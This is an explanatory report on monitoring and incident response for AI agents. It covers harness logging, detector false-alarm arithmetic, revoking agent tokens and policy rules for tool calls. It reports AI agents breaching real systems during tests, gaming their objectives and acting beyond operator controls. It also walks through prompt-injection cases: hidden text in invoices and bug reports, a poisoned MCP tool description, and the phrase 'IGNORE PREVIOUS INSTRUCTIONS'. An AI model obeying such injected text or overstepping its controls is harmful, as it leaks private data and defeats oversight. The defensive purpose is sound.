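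With the postmark-mcp package, for example, the harness would have recorded an email to one recipient and a result of "success". The email service could have recorded two recipients, including the package's developer, who was blind-copied. Only a comparison of the two records would have exposed the difference, so the sample record includes the mail server's message number.

An agent's own explanation is weaker evidence than either log because the model writes it, and injected instructions can influence it, as they did when Copilot left the EchoLeak email out of its answer. Even the harness's records are unsafe if the agent can edit them, as a coding agent with broad access to the computer it runs on might be able to. The harness should send each record immediately to a store where the agent has no permission to change or delete records.

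TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, recommends treating the agent's account of events "as just a claim, not evidence". That is good advice for the model's explanation but too strict for the records kept by the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. If an assistant reads a stranger's invoice and then emails a payroll file outside the firm, investigators can use the mail server's logs to prove that the file left, but only the harness's records can show them that the assistant had just read the invoice.

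With a hosted agent, the vendor runs the harness and decides which records to share. The customer still controls the logs of its own drive, database and login service. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted contracts to cover evidence and audit rights. A useful contract term would specify which fields the vendor must export, how quickly it must deliver them and how long it must keep them.

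### Why an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms

Many products try to detect injected text before the model acts on it. Suppose a large organisation's agents read 100,000 inputs a day, such as emails and web pages, and 10 are malicious. Suppose also that its detector catches 90% of malicious inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

The detector catches 9 of the 10 attacks. It also flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless inputs, or about 1,000. The SOC therefore receives about 1,009 alerts, of which 9, or 0.9%, are real. At five minutes per alert, analysts need about 84 hours to review one day's alerts.

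| Share of attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

Catching every attack barely changes the result, while cutting false alarms tenfold makes the workload almost manageable. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 11,000 harmless inputs.

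Published results are close to the first two rows. In 2025, Meta tested two versions of its free classifier for malicious prompts, Prompt Guard 2, on English text with the false-alarm rate set at 1%. The larger version caught 97.5% of attacks and the smaller one 88.7%. At the volumes above, even the larger version would produce about 1,000 false alarms for 10 real ones. Meta used its own data, so results on a firm's emails could be better or worse. Newer detectors may be better, but a buyer should ask what share of attacks they catch at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or lower, preferably on the firm's own mail.

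Small firms can check their alerts more easily. If Priya's assistant reads 200 emails a day, a 1% false-alarm rate produces two false alerts a day, which somebody can check quickly. But after a year of false alarms, nobody may look carefully at the real one.

A detector can still be useful if the SOC doesn't treat every flag as an alert. The SOC could store each flag in the session's record and alert only if the agent later reads private data and sends something outside. If this happens after 1% of the false flags, the 1,000 false alerts fall to 10. If all nine detected attacks also follow this path, 9 of the remaining 19 alerts are real. But an attack that only changes a supplier's bank details would not trigger an alert.

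A true-or-false field like Microsoft's gives the customer less room to adjust, because the vendor has already chosen how suspicious a text must be before the field becomes true. A customer with many false alarms can't change that threshold from the log.

### What counts as normal for an agent

A SOC can also record what an account normally does and alert on large departures from it. This works well for a payroll program that reads the same four tables every night, but less well for Priya's assistant, which may open 15 files on a quiet Tuesday and 90 at the end of the month.

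Suppose an agent opens 40 files on an average day, with a standard deviation of 15. A common rule of thumb is to alert at three standard deviations above the average, which is 85 files here. Opening the month-end invoices would trigger the alert, but the theft of one payroll file would not, because it adds only one to the day's count.

Comparing sessions that have the same kind of task is better than counting files. If 300 invoice sessions have read the ledger and none has opened payroll, the first one that opens payroll is worth checking, even on a day with little file activity. This requires the harness to record each session's task, because the shared drive's log doesn't show whether a session was for invoices or for Priya's question about salaries.

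A TechRadar contributor recommends building the baseline from the logs of the systems the agent acts on, since customers control those logs even when a vendor runs the agent. This is the more practical option for most firms today, although they lose the record of what task the agent was given. The SOC also needs to rebuild the baseline when the vendor changes the model, because the new model may do the same work with different tools. If an attacker is already active while the SOC collects its examples, the baseline will include the attack as normal behaviour.

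### How much text to keep

Logging everything the model reads is expensive, partly because the harness sends the same text repeatedly. In OpenTelemetry's format, the input messages field for each model call contains the chat history given to the model for that call. Suppose a session has ten model calls, each adding 2,000 tokens of new text. The first record has 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000, and the tenth 20,000. The ten records together contain 110,000 tokens, of which only 20,000 are new.

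At roughly four bytes per token, that is 440 kilobytes per session, compared with 80 if the harness stores each piece of text once. At 10,000 sessions a day, 90 days of records would take up about 396 gigabytes, or 72 if each piece of text is stored once. Many SIEM vendors charge by the amount of data they receive, so it makes sense to send the SIEM only the short records and keep the text in cheaper storage.

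For production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it in the span. Its April 2026 version still listed a common format for the reference as a "TODO", so each firm had to invent one. It also recommends that software call the storage function for every operation, even when the telemetry system keeps only a sample of spans. A SOC should insist on this, because a sample of one session in a hundred may be enough for a developer to diagnose slow software but could omit the session in which a payroll file was stolen.

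Sensitive content in logs is harder to deal with than volume. If the assistant opens the payroll file and the harness logs everything it reads, the log will contain everybody's salary. Analysts who had no right to open the original can read the copy, and an attacker who gets into the log store can steal it. If the agent finds an access token, as at PocketOS, the log will contain that too. But without the text, an investigator may be unable to show what the agent was told to do. MeriTalk reports that participants at NIST's workshop saw the same conflict.

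NIST's existing control AU-3(3) addresses part of the privacy risk of logging by requiring organisations to limit the personal information in audit records to elements identified in a privacy risk assessment. A firm that applied it strictly might remove all message text from its logs, losing the injected instruction as well as personal information such as salaries.

A better compromise is to treat the two kinds of text differently. The invoice came from outside and may contain the attack, so the firm should keep an exact copy, including any hidden white text. For the payroll file, the firm usually needs to log only the name, the version and a hash, because the original is still on its drive. The harness can remove passwords and tokens before it stores anything. The full text of outgoing messages can go in a restricted store that requires a second person's approval to open. The assistant may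 still quote a salary in its next message, but this approach keeps most private data out of the log while preserving most of the evidence.

The firm also has to decide how long to keep the records. AU-11, NIST's control on retention, does not set a period, and TechRadar's contributor describes 90 days as typical. The same article cites recent delays in reporting harm caused by AI agents during training or evaluation. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, so an organisation that kept logs for 90 days would have had six days left to save them. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then 90-day retention would have deleted the records of the breaches.

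The short records are small enough to keep for a year. At two kilobytes per record, 100,000 tool calls a day produce about 73 gigabytes a year. The firm could delete the stored text earlier, perhaps after six months, unless an investigation needs it. An analyst would still have the name and hash of every invoice the assistant had read.

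## What changes when the incident involves an agent?

A SOC needs a procedure to follow after an alert, and US organisations often take theirs from NIST's incident-response guide, SP 800-61. Until 2025, the guide divided the work into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In the current edition, SP 800-61r3, Nelson and colleagues organised it around the CSF instead, and all six CSF Functions have a role (NIST, 2025). Govern, Identify and Protect mostly cover preparation. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, and the organisation uses what it learns to improve the rest.

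Responding to an incident that involves an agent takes the same steps, but some familiar actions have less effect. Suppose Marek, a developer at a company that sells booking software, has an agent that fixes bugs. It runs on a company server and holds three separate tokens for the support mailbox where customers report bugs, the company's code repository, and the cloud account that runs the product.

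At 09:40, the agent reads a bug report with hidden instructions. At 09:47, it creates a new access key for the cloud account. At 09:49, it adds a repository job that will send a copy of the customer database to an outside address every night at 02:00. At 09:52, it emails the new key to the attacker. A SOC rule raises an alert when an agent creates an access key, and Leila, the analyst on duty, opens the alert at 10:05.

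SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic could contact hadn't noticed until Anthropic told them.

### Why isolating the server is not enough

Responders usually cut an infected computer off from the network. Leila does this to the agent's server at 10:08, and the agent can no longer reach anything. But the mail, repository and cloud services still accept the agent's tokens, so anyone with a copy of one can use it from another computer. Leila doesn't know whether the attacker has copies, but the agent could run commands on the server, so it may have been able to read the file where the harness keeps the tokens.

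| What Leila has to deal with | State after she isolates the server | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Running, but cut off | Pausing it in the harness |
| The three tokens | Valid | Revoking each one at the service that accepts it |
| The new access key | Valid, and the attacker has it | Disabling it in the cloud account |
| The nightly job | Due to run at 02:00 on the repository provider's machines | Disabling it in the repository |

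According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents were concerned that isolating a single host may not be enough, because an agent can use many tools and connected services. They wanted more attention to "authorization-scoped containment", which means cutting back what the agent's credentials allow. If a vendor hosts the agent, this may be the only containment a customer can carry out, because the customer has no server to isolate.

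### Stop, revoke, preserve

NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommend preserving evidence, shutting agents down and revoking credentials in their practices of 16 October 2026. A responder still has to decide what to do first with a particular set of tokens. For Marek's agent, a sensible order would be:

1. Pause the agent in the harness, along with any other agent that uses the same tokens.
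2. Revoke the cloud token and disable the new access key, then list the account's keys again in case somebody has made another.
3. Revoke the repository token and disable the nightly job.
4. Revoke the mail token.
5. Copy the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest.

Pausing the agent comes first because it takes seconds. If the agent made a tool call every three seconds, it could make 200 more while Leila spent ten minutes copying evidence. Pausing is also better than killing the process, because killing it would erase anything the harness hadn't saved.

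The cloud token comes next because its holder can delete data and create more keys. The nightly job can wait a few minutes, since it won't run until 02:00. The mail token comes last here, but it should come first if the support mailbox receives password-reset links for the cloud account.

Revoking a token may not be enough to end an agent's access. The harness may automatically request a replacement, so Leila also has to withdraw the permission Marek gave the agent. Some services check only a token's signature and expiry time, so a one-hour token issued at 09:55 could work until 10:55 even after she revokes it. For those services, she also has to block the agent's account.

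Sometimes the person who discovers a leaked credential can't revoke it. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises an article on the security news site BleepingComputer, sponsored by the identity security company BeyondTrust. The article gives the example of OpenCode, which told some users of its hosted service that their access keys for outside providers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had leaked. The leak affected 1.4% of users, and some reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the providers that issued the keys could cancel them, at the request of account holders who might not know about the leak.

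Leila should record each token's identifier and when she revoked it, so that any later attempt to use the token stands out. The agencies also recommend keeping the tool calls that a safeguard rejected, according to National Law Review. Rejected calls are easy to overlook because they did no damage, but they can reveal what else the attacker was after. The agencies' list of evidence includes the model's weights, which Marek's company doesn't have, so it can only ask the vendor to keep the version that was running that morning.

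Leila should be careful about using an AI assistant to read the evidence, because the bug report still contains hidden instructions that could affect her assistant too. The agencies recommend treating an agent's outputs as possible attacks on the systems that monitor it, and checking conclusions with people and with a model from a different family.

Pausing an agent can also do harm. If Marek's agent is halfway through moving the database to a new format, stopping it could take the product offline. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), advises teams to build one "containment decision tree" in advance, covering what they can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing would cause (Saul, 2026). For Marek's agent, the tree could be as short as "pause it at once, unless it is changing the database, in which case revoke the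 mail and repository tokens and call Marek".

### Why replaying the prompt may not reproduce the act

Marek may want to confirm the cause by giving the agent the same bug report again, on a test system with fake tokens. This often works for ordinary malware, because it usually does the same thing with the same input, but an agent may ignore the hidden text the second time.

Rerunning an agent after an incident may not reproduce what it did. The software around a model normally picks each piece of output partly at random, using probabilities the model calculates, and the vendor may have updated the model since the incident. The inputs may also have changed. For example, if the agent opened a link in a bug report, the attacker could have replaced the page with something harmless. The agent's memory may also contain new notes.

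Suppose the hidden text works in 5% of runs. Marek could run the test 20 times and still have a 36% chance of never seeing it work (0.95²⁰). He would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, assuming the conditions are unchanged and the runs are independent. Reproducing the exact sequence of actions is harder still. If the agent made 12 decisions and would repeat each one 90% of the time, it would follow the same path in only 28% of runs, although other paths might lead to the same theft.

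So a failed test doesn't rule out the bug report as the cause. A successful test is good evidence, but it proves only that the text can cause the theft, and something else might have caused it that morning.

Kyriakos Lambros, who directs AI standards at the agent security company Zenity, argued in the abstract of his workshop talk that forensics "collapse without a reproducibility envelope captured before the incident". The abstract doesn't list what the envelope contains. For Marek's agent, it would need to include detailed logs of every tool call, the full results the tools returned, and the model's settings. With these, an investigator can at least repeat the test under nearly the same conditions. SC Media's columnist wants evaluation companies to keep a similar record of the version and configuration behind each test run. According to the column, several disclosures by AI companies came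 from one faulty test scenario. Customers would need such records to find out whether the fault affected their own tests.

Replaying the recorded tool calls is more reliable. Leila can send the 09:47 request for a new key to a test account and see whether the company's new permissions block it. This doesn't involve rerunning the model, so the result doesn't depend on chance. The agencies recommend a check like this before restarting an agent.

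### Cleaning up before a restart

Marek's agent could be hijacked again within minutes of a restart, because the malicious bug report is still in the support mailbox. Leila has to save a copy of the report, put the original out of the agent's reach, and search for similar messages.

She also has to look for anything the agent left behind. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) covers a Center for Internet Security report warning that injected text can persist in an agent's databases, in mailboxes and in cloud storage. In one demonstration, Morris II, an email with a malicious prompt entered the database that an email assistant searched. The assistant then wrote new emails containing private information and the same prompt. If the bug report worked like this, Leila would have to check every message the agent had sent since 09:40 and warn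 the recipients.

The Mitiga executive's opinion piece in TechRadar has a useful list of other places to look: newly connected applications, published software packages, changes to repositories, notes left for other agents, and webhooks (automatic messages from one service to another). The nightly job is a change to the repository, so an analyst working through this list would find it.

For the restart, the agencies recommend rebuilding the harness and its tool settings from known-good versions, testing that the monitors, logs, shutdown controls and permission limits work, and recording who accepted the remaining risk. Leila can check most of this in an afternoon. She can't check whether the vendor has made the model more resistant to hidden instructions, so the company should give the agent narrower access tokens whatever the vendor promises.

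### Attack or malfunction?

NIST staff proposed two categories of AI incident at the workshop (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). In the first, "AI Under Attack", somebody compromises the security of an AI system, such as through prompt injection. In the second, "Misuse or malfunction", the use or failure of an AI system causes harm without a security compromise. Examples include criminals getting help from a model and a model gaming the measure it is supposed to optimise.

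The October practices add a third term, "SI control incident", for when an agent seriously breaches its operator's controls and neither the operator nor an attacker told it to. Prompt injection therefore doesn't count as one. An event that could easily have become a control incident is called a "near-miss".

The theft at Marek's company is therefore an attack on AI and not a control incident. If the agent had created the key and emailed it out without hidden instructions, the theft would probably be a control incident. But by 11:00, Leila would have nearly the same evidence in both cases:

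| Evidence at 11:00 | If hidden text directed the agent | If the agent acted on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Requests came from the agent's server with valid tokens | Expected | Expected |
| It created an access key | Expected | Possible, as a way around a failing test |
| It emailed the key to an outsider | Expected | Possible, as a misguided attempt to help a customer test a fix |
| Leila has found no hidden text so far | Possible, because she hasn't checked everything | Expected |

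The nightly job makes an attack much more likely, but Leila may not have found it yet. If the agent had read 60 bug reports and 200 code files that morning, checking them for the instructions at one minute each would take more than four hours. The instructions might also have entered the agent's memory a week earlier. Failing to find them would therefore be only weak evidence against an attack, although finding them would nearly confirm one.

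The BeyondTrust article makes the same criticism of the agencies' definition. It argues that responders rarely know an agent's intent during an incident, but they do have an identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. BeyondTrust sells identity management products, but Leila's position at 11:00 supports the argument.

Some events are hard to categorize even when all the facts are known. SC Media describes an OpenAI test in which the model's instructions named a fictional target and ruled out internet access. But the test environment could reach the internet, the target's name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real site. The operator had told the model to attack a target with that name but did not intend it to attack a real company, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the action was instructed.

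Leila might be tempted to assume a malfunction, based on past incidents. In slides for the workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents, most of which involved no attacker. But those incidents predate today's agents. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* quotes a similar prediction by Craig Porter, an analyst at the research company Gartner, that internal policy violations, including misguided AI behaviour, will cause at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions. The forecast covers transactions, which may not resemble the cases that reach a SOC.

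Even if Porter's figure applied to Leila's alerts, she should start by assuming an attack. If one alert in five involves an attacker, treating all five as attacks means four unnecessary responses. That is worthwhile if missing an attacker would do more than four times as much harm as one unnecessary response. Marek might lose a morning's work if she revokes three tokens by mistake, but the company could lose its customer database if she leaves them valid during an attack.

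### What depends on the label

The label affects how the company responds. If text in the bug report hijacked the agent, the company should search for the same text elsewhere and restrict what the agent may do after reading messages from outsiders. If the agent acted on its own, the company should look for the same behaviour in other agents that use the same model, even if they never read outside messages. It should also tell the vendor, whose other customers may have the same problem.

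Different people may also take charge. A SOC would normally lead the response to an attack, but a company might hand a malfunction to the team that built the agent, which may not think to revoke tokens or save logs. Porter recommends bringing in legal staff, model owners and business owners under rules agreed in advance. He also found that organisations have no shared definition of an AI incident, so two departments could each assume the other is responsible.

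Reporting also depends on the label. According to National Law Review, the agencies ask organisations to meet their legal duties first, including any duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, and then invite voluntary reports of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's AI centre and its counterpart at the NSA. National Law Review expects the new definitions to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. An insurer could then ask how many control incidents a company had last year, and Marek's company would have to decide whether to include the theft.

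Legal deadlines may arrive before Leila finds the cause of the theft. Under the EU's data protection law, a company generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach after becoming aware of it, whether the cause was an attack or an accident. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a US Senate bill that would give the Pentagon's large AI suppliers the same 72 hours to report security incidents. Leila should record the theft as "agent incident, cause unknown", let the lawyers begin with what the company lost, and add the cause when she finds it.

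An organisation could also miss a control incident because it doesn't look like a security problem. The agencies' examples include unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders. The TechRadar piece mentions a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, which went undetected for 72 days. There was no break-in for ordinary intrusion alerts to detect.

### Do the October practices leave out identity?

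The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say companies using such agents may apply them too. TechRadar's contributor thinks this audience is too narrow, because the organisations harmed by test agents were not testing anything themselves. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 cases that four AI companies disclosed between July and October reached an outside party.

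He also objects that the practice on monitoring lists four layers (model, harness, host and network) and leaves out identity. That would exclude the records of who granted a token and what somebody did with it. Mitiga sells security for cloud services, so it would gain if customers monitored identities and cloud accounts more closely. Even so, the omission matters to Leila because her alert came from the cloud account's log, which is not clearly part of any of the four layers.

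The practices do address identity. They recommend least privilege and revoking any credentials the agent accessed, and they refer to a government report on protecting identity tokens, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes. The BeyondTrust article even presents identity as the strongest part of the practices, though the agencies seldom use the word. BeyondTrust drew on the practices for prevention and response, while the company that criticized the agencies drew on the practice for monitoring, so the two reached nearly opposite conclusions despite having similar commercial interests. NIST could satisfy both by adding identity logs to the list of layers.

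The contributor also notes that the practices advise an AI company to revoke credentials "under the organization's control". If a test agent got into Marek's repository with a stolen token, the AI company could shut down the agent, but Marek's company would have to cancel the token.

### Lambros and Saul on the playbook

SOC teams use playbooks, each of which lists the steps for handling a common kind of incident, such as a compromised account. The workshop's speakers, whose abstracts appear in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), disagreed about how much playbooks need to change.

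Lambros held that the incident response life cycle still applies and that teams should not start again, but that agents open a "crack" in each phase wide enough to stop current plans from working. Saul held that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline", only the same planning cycle applied to new assets, people and failures. But he also wrote that each phase "requires rethinking", which brings him closer to Lambros than the first quotation suggests.

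| Part of the response | What Saul's view adds to the playbook | What Lambros's view adds |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | An inventory of models, agents and tools, and logs of prompts | A record that lets investigators reconstruct a session |
| Detection | Familiarity with failures such as prompt injection | Signals from the model's reasoning |
| Containment | A choice made in advance about stopping an agent in the middle of a task | Limits on what the agent is authorised to do, in place of network isolation |
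| Recovery | Help from the engineers who maintain the model | Evidence for governance staff as well as repaired software |

A SOC that followed Saul could take its playbook for a compromised cloud account and add Marek's agent, its tokens and Marek's phone number. That playbook probably already includes revoking credentials. A SOC that followed Lambros would check whether each step still works, and would notice that a playbook for an infected server starts with isolation. Leila followed the server playbook at 10:08. Lambros's advice would have prevented this mistake, but Saul's might have too, because the first task on his slides is to catalogue the keys, roles and tokens that software uses.

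Lambros is less convincing on detection. A customer may not have access to a hosted model's reasoning, and the written reasoning may not show what caused an action. The cloud log was enough for Leila's alert, but it would not have helped if the agent had misused a permission it exercised every day. A SOC would then need a record of what the model had read.

RockCyber's *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), on what appears to be Lambros's own website, argues that ordinary response plans assume a human adversary, and that when the actor is a model, "containment means correcting its behavior". Marek's company can't retrain its vendor's model, and even the vendor would need far longer than Leila has. The workshop abstract instead puts authorisation at the centre of containment, which gives her something she can do in minutes.

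Both men work for companies that sell products related to their advice. Zenity secures agents, and AWS provides the cloud services that many agents use. Since both men agree on keeping the life cycle, a SOC can start with Saul's inventory and then test each containment step against an agent with several tokens. One exercise with a harmless test agent would show whether anyone knows how to revoke all its tokens.

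### What NIST plans to change

NIST's November 2026 report on the workshop, Internal Report 8621, warns that traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI, according to MeriTalk. Participants also warned that attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. For a sense of the speed, BeyondTrust's figures show that coding agents issued about 1.28 million commands over four weeks in response to about 132,000 requests, nearly ten per request.

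ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted monitoring of the model's reasoning, stronger management of agents' credentials, common formats for reporting incidents, better ways to preserve evidence, and practice exercises with failing agents. They also discussed keeping records of the models, data sources, identities and outside suppliers each system depends on. With such a record, Leila could have looked up the agent's three tokens at 10:05.

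NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 and is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The theft at Marek's company would belong in Part A, but Leila wouldn't know that in the first hour. Both parts should therefore begin with pausing the agent, revoking its tokens and saving its records, which are the right steps in either case.

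A revision could draw on Nelson's (2026) slides, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, which classify incidents by the role AI plays, such as the target of an attack or a tool for deceiving people. Responders can sometimes recognise AI's role before they can recognise an intention. The revision could also use outside work, such as the response framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), which has sections on aligning it with SP 800-61r3 and on dividing responsibilities between AI providers and customers.

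NIST has set no deadlines for any of this and says the scope may change with feedback. Its last full revision of SP 800-61 came out in 2025, 13 years after the edition it replaced.

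## How can a threat or a principle be turned into a rule?

Priya's firm and Marek's company don't have to wait for NIST's revision, because they can write rules for their own agents now. Eight steps give a rule all five parts of an actionable requirement:

1. Name the harmful action.
2. State what must always or never be true.
3. Find the log fields that show it.
4. Write the condition.
5. Set a severity and an owner.
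6. Decide what software does automatically and what a person does next.
7. Test the rule with a simulated attack.
8. File the result as audit evidence under a named framework clause.

The sequence is a suggestion and not part of any standard.

### Name the action, not the text

Splunk's published detection rule *MCP Prompt Injection* searches MCP traffic for malicious phrases such as "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". Priya's invoice contains no such phrase, so the rule would miss it. Splunk also warns that training material about prompt injection and people reporting attempts can cause false alarms. The rule might catch a careless attacker, but Splunk disables it by default.

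An attacker can word a request in endless ways but has far fewer ways to get a payroll file out of a firm. A rule on prompt injection should therefore target the harmful action, which is sending private data to someone who shouldn't have it.

Rules for tool use need more thought because each action may look normal. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on an agent that handles invoices for a finance team. The team had approved an outside server that checks bank details, without a separate security review. A developer then updated the tool's description to include a hidden instruction to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary to the next check. The server returned a plausible answer and passed the summary to the attacker. Every step was within the agent's normal limits, but security teams can instead look for calls to a tool whose description has changed since the firm approved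 it.

The identity rule can start from NIST's October principles, which say an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. A team can turn this into a rule by identifying actions that would clearly violate it, such as using the agent's token from another computer or for something the task doesn't require.

### Write it as "always" or "never"

| Rule | Statement |
|---|---|
| Injection | A session that has read outside content never sends private data to a destination outside the task's allowed list. |
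| Tool | Every tool the agent calls always has the description the firm approved. |
| Identity | Only the assigned workload ever uses the agent's token, and only within the task's permissions. |

Software can check statements like these while the agent is running. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which turns such statements into small checking programs. In one example, a policy requires approval before a refund and limits the amount. The checker follows the sequence of tool calls and blocks any refund without prior approval.

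ContrAgent uses a formal logic in which G means "always" and F means "eventually". A rule that every refund must lead to a receipt would be G(refund → F receipt). The checker can't report a violation of this rule in the middle of a session because the receipt may still arrive. "Never" rules are therefore better for blocking harm, and "eventually" rules are better for reviewing finished sessions.

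Xiao and colleagues also separate what the agent must do from what its surroundings must provide. The tool rule, for example, assumes that the harness checks the same description the model reads. If it doesn't, the absence of alerts does not show that the agent followed the rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that, when the assumption holds, a live check of a "never" rule agrees with a later check of the full recording. A team can therefore try a rule on last month's sessions before switching it on, provided it kept the necessary fields.

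### Find the fields

*AgentLTL* (2026), another system for checking sequences of calls, records each call's tool name, inputs, result and position in the sequence. These records are enough to check that an approval came before a refund, but Priya's and Marek's employers need more.

| Rule | Fields from logs | Lists the firm must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Sources read, their labels, and the recipients of each message | Allowed destinations for each task |
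| Tool | Hash of the current description and input format | Hash of the approved version |
| Identity | Token identifier, workload, action and record | Assigned workload, task permissions and end time |

The lists will probably take more work than the logs. For the invoice task, software could copy the suppliers' addresses from the ledger. It must not copy them from the invoices, because an invoice may come from an attacker.

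The layout of a log affects how easy it is to search, as Elastic, a company that sells security monitoring software, found when it recorded its own developers' coding agents. The first version, described in Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, stored most details in nested fields, which made searching miserable. Elastic then moved the tool name, command, file path and MCP server to the top level of each record. It chose not to log prompts, file contents or model responses, and engineers accepted the project without objecting to its purpose. The injection rule can also work without the full text, as long as the harness labels each source as private or outside.

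### Write the condition

The injection rule, in pseudocode:

```
RULE  private-data-out
WHEN  the agent asks to send anything outside the firm
IF    the session has read outside content
AND   the session has read private data
AND   any recipient is not on the task's allowed list
THEN  hold the message and alert
```

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, write a stricter version in one line of Datalog, a language for querying databases:

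```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The FORGE system blocks any action that sends something outside, depends on untrusted input and carries sensitive data. Further rules pass the "tainted" and "secret" marks to anything that depends on a marked event. These rules could also deal with the malicious note in the assistant's memory, if the system keeps a record between sessions that the note came from an outside invoice. Priya's version adds the allowed list so that the assistant can still email known suppliers.

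The tool rule compares two hashes:

```
RULE  changed-tool
WHEN  the agent asks to call a tool
IF    the tool is not on the approved list
OR    the hash of its description and input format has changed
THEN  block the call and open a change request
```

The harness should make the same comparison when a server sends its tool list, before the model reads the descriptions. In Microsoft's example, checking only at the tool call would stop the agent from sending the summary, but only after it had collected the 30 invoices.

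The service that receives the token enforces the identity rule:

```
RULE  token-out-of-bounds
WHEN  a service receives an agent's token
IF    the request comes from a different workload
OR    the action is outside the task's permissions
OR    the task has ended
THEN  refuse the request and alert
```

An attacker who copied the cloud token from Marek's agent would fail the workload check. The agent itself would fail the permission check when it tried to create an access key, because fixing bugs doesn't require one.

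The financial SOC design by Fatouros and colleagues attaches a "Security Context" to each workflow that specifies the user, the allowed tools, the data the workflow may access and an expiry time. Later steps can narrow these limits but never widen them. If the context is missing, the system refuses the request and logs which limit it enforced. The identity rule should treat missing information the same way, or an attacker could avoid the rule by leaving out a field.

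### Set the severity, owner and response

Published rules can suggest a severity. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) assigns high severity and a risk score of 73 when an AI tool accesses files such as stored passwords. Another Elastic rule (2026) assigns critical severity and a score of 99 when an AI coding tool, or a program it started directly, triggers an existing endpoint alert. But a vendor doesn't know what an agent at Priya's firm handles or who is on duty there.

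| Rule | Severity | Owner | Automatic response | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | High | Analyst on duty | Hold the message and pause the session | Find the outside text and ask the user about the recipient |
| Tool | Medium, or high if the tool handles money or private data | The tool's named owner | Block the tool | Compare the two descriptions, then approve or remove the tool |
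| Identity | Critical for a wrong workload, medium for a refused action | Analyst on duty | Refuse the request, and revoke the token if the workload is wrong | Follow the playbook for an agent with several tokens |

A firm without a SOC could name its IT provider as the owner, if the contract covers nights and weekends.

Rules that block too much can leave a firm with no protection. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, a 2026 paper on turning written instructions into enforceable policies, warns on the basis of field testing that rules which are too narrow lead developers to disable protections entirely. Elastic decided only to log tool calls at first, because developers uninstall software that slows them down.

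A trial period is a good way to test a rule before enforcing it. CNCF (2026), a foundation for open-source cloud software, describes Prempti, an experimental tool that checks a coding agent's tool calls before they run and can allow a call, deny it or ask the user. CNCF recommends starting in a mode that only records what the rules would have done, and adjusting the rules before blocking anything.

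A team also has to decide what happens if the checking software crashes. The coding tool Cursor lets the action proceed by default, although administrators can choose to block it. The system in *Autoformalization* blocks it. Blocking is safer for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, where a delay usually does less harm than a mistake. The firm can reasonably let the agent continue when it is reading public web pages.

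### When to block and when only to alert

| Rule | Likely false alarms | Block when | Only alert when | Attack it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection | A supplier's new address, or a new payroll provider | The session has read confidential files | The private data is low-risk, such as a staff calendar | Private data sent to an allowed destination |
| Tool | A corrected typing error, or a routine update | The tool can pay, send or read private data | The tool only reads public information | New code behind the same description |
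| Identity | A move to a spare server, or an unusual but proper request | The service can verify the workload, or the action is outside the permissions | The only sign is a new network address | A hijacked agent doing permitted work |

Instead of blocking or allowing a held email, software can turn it into a request for approval. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) describes this as one way to rewrite a risky action. Priya would see a draft with the recipient and the attached file clearly marked. She might still approve it without reading it, so payroll files should require a second person's approval.

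The tool rule could create a lot of work at a large company. Elastic found more than 300 different MCP servers in use, and 86% of them had only one or two users each. Reviewing every description would take more time than many of these servers are worth. A company could block the rarely used ones until somebody asks for them and agrees to be responsible for them.

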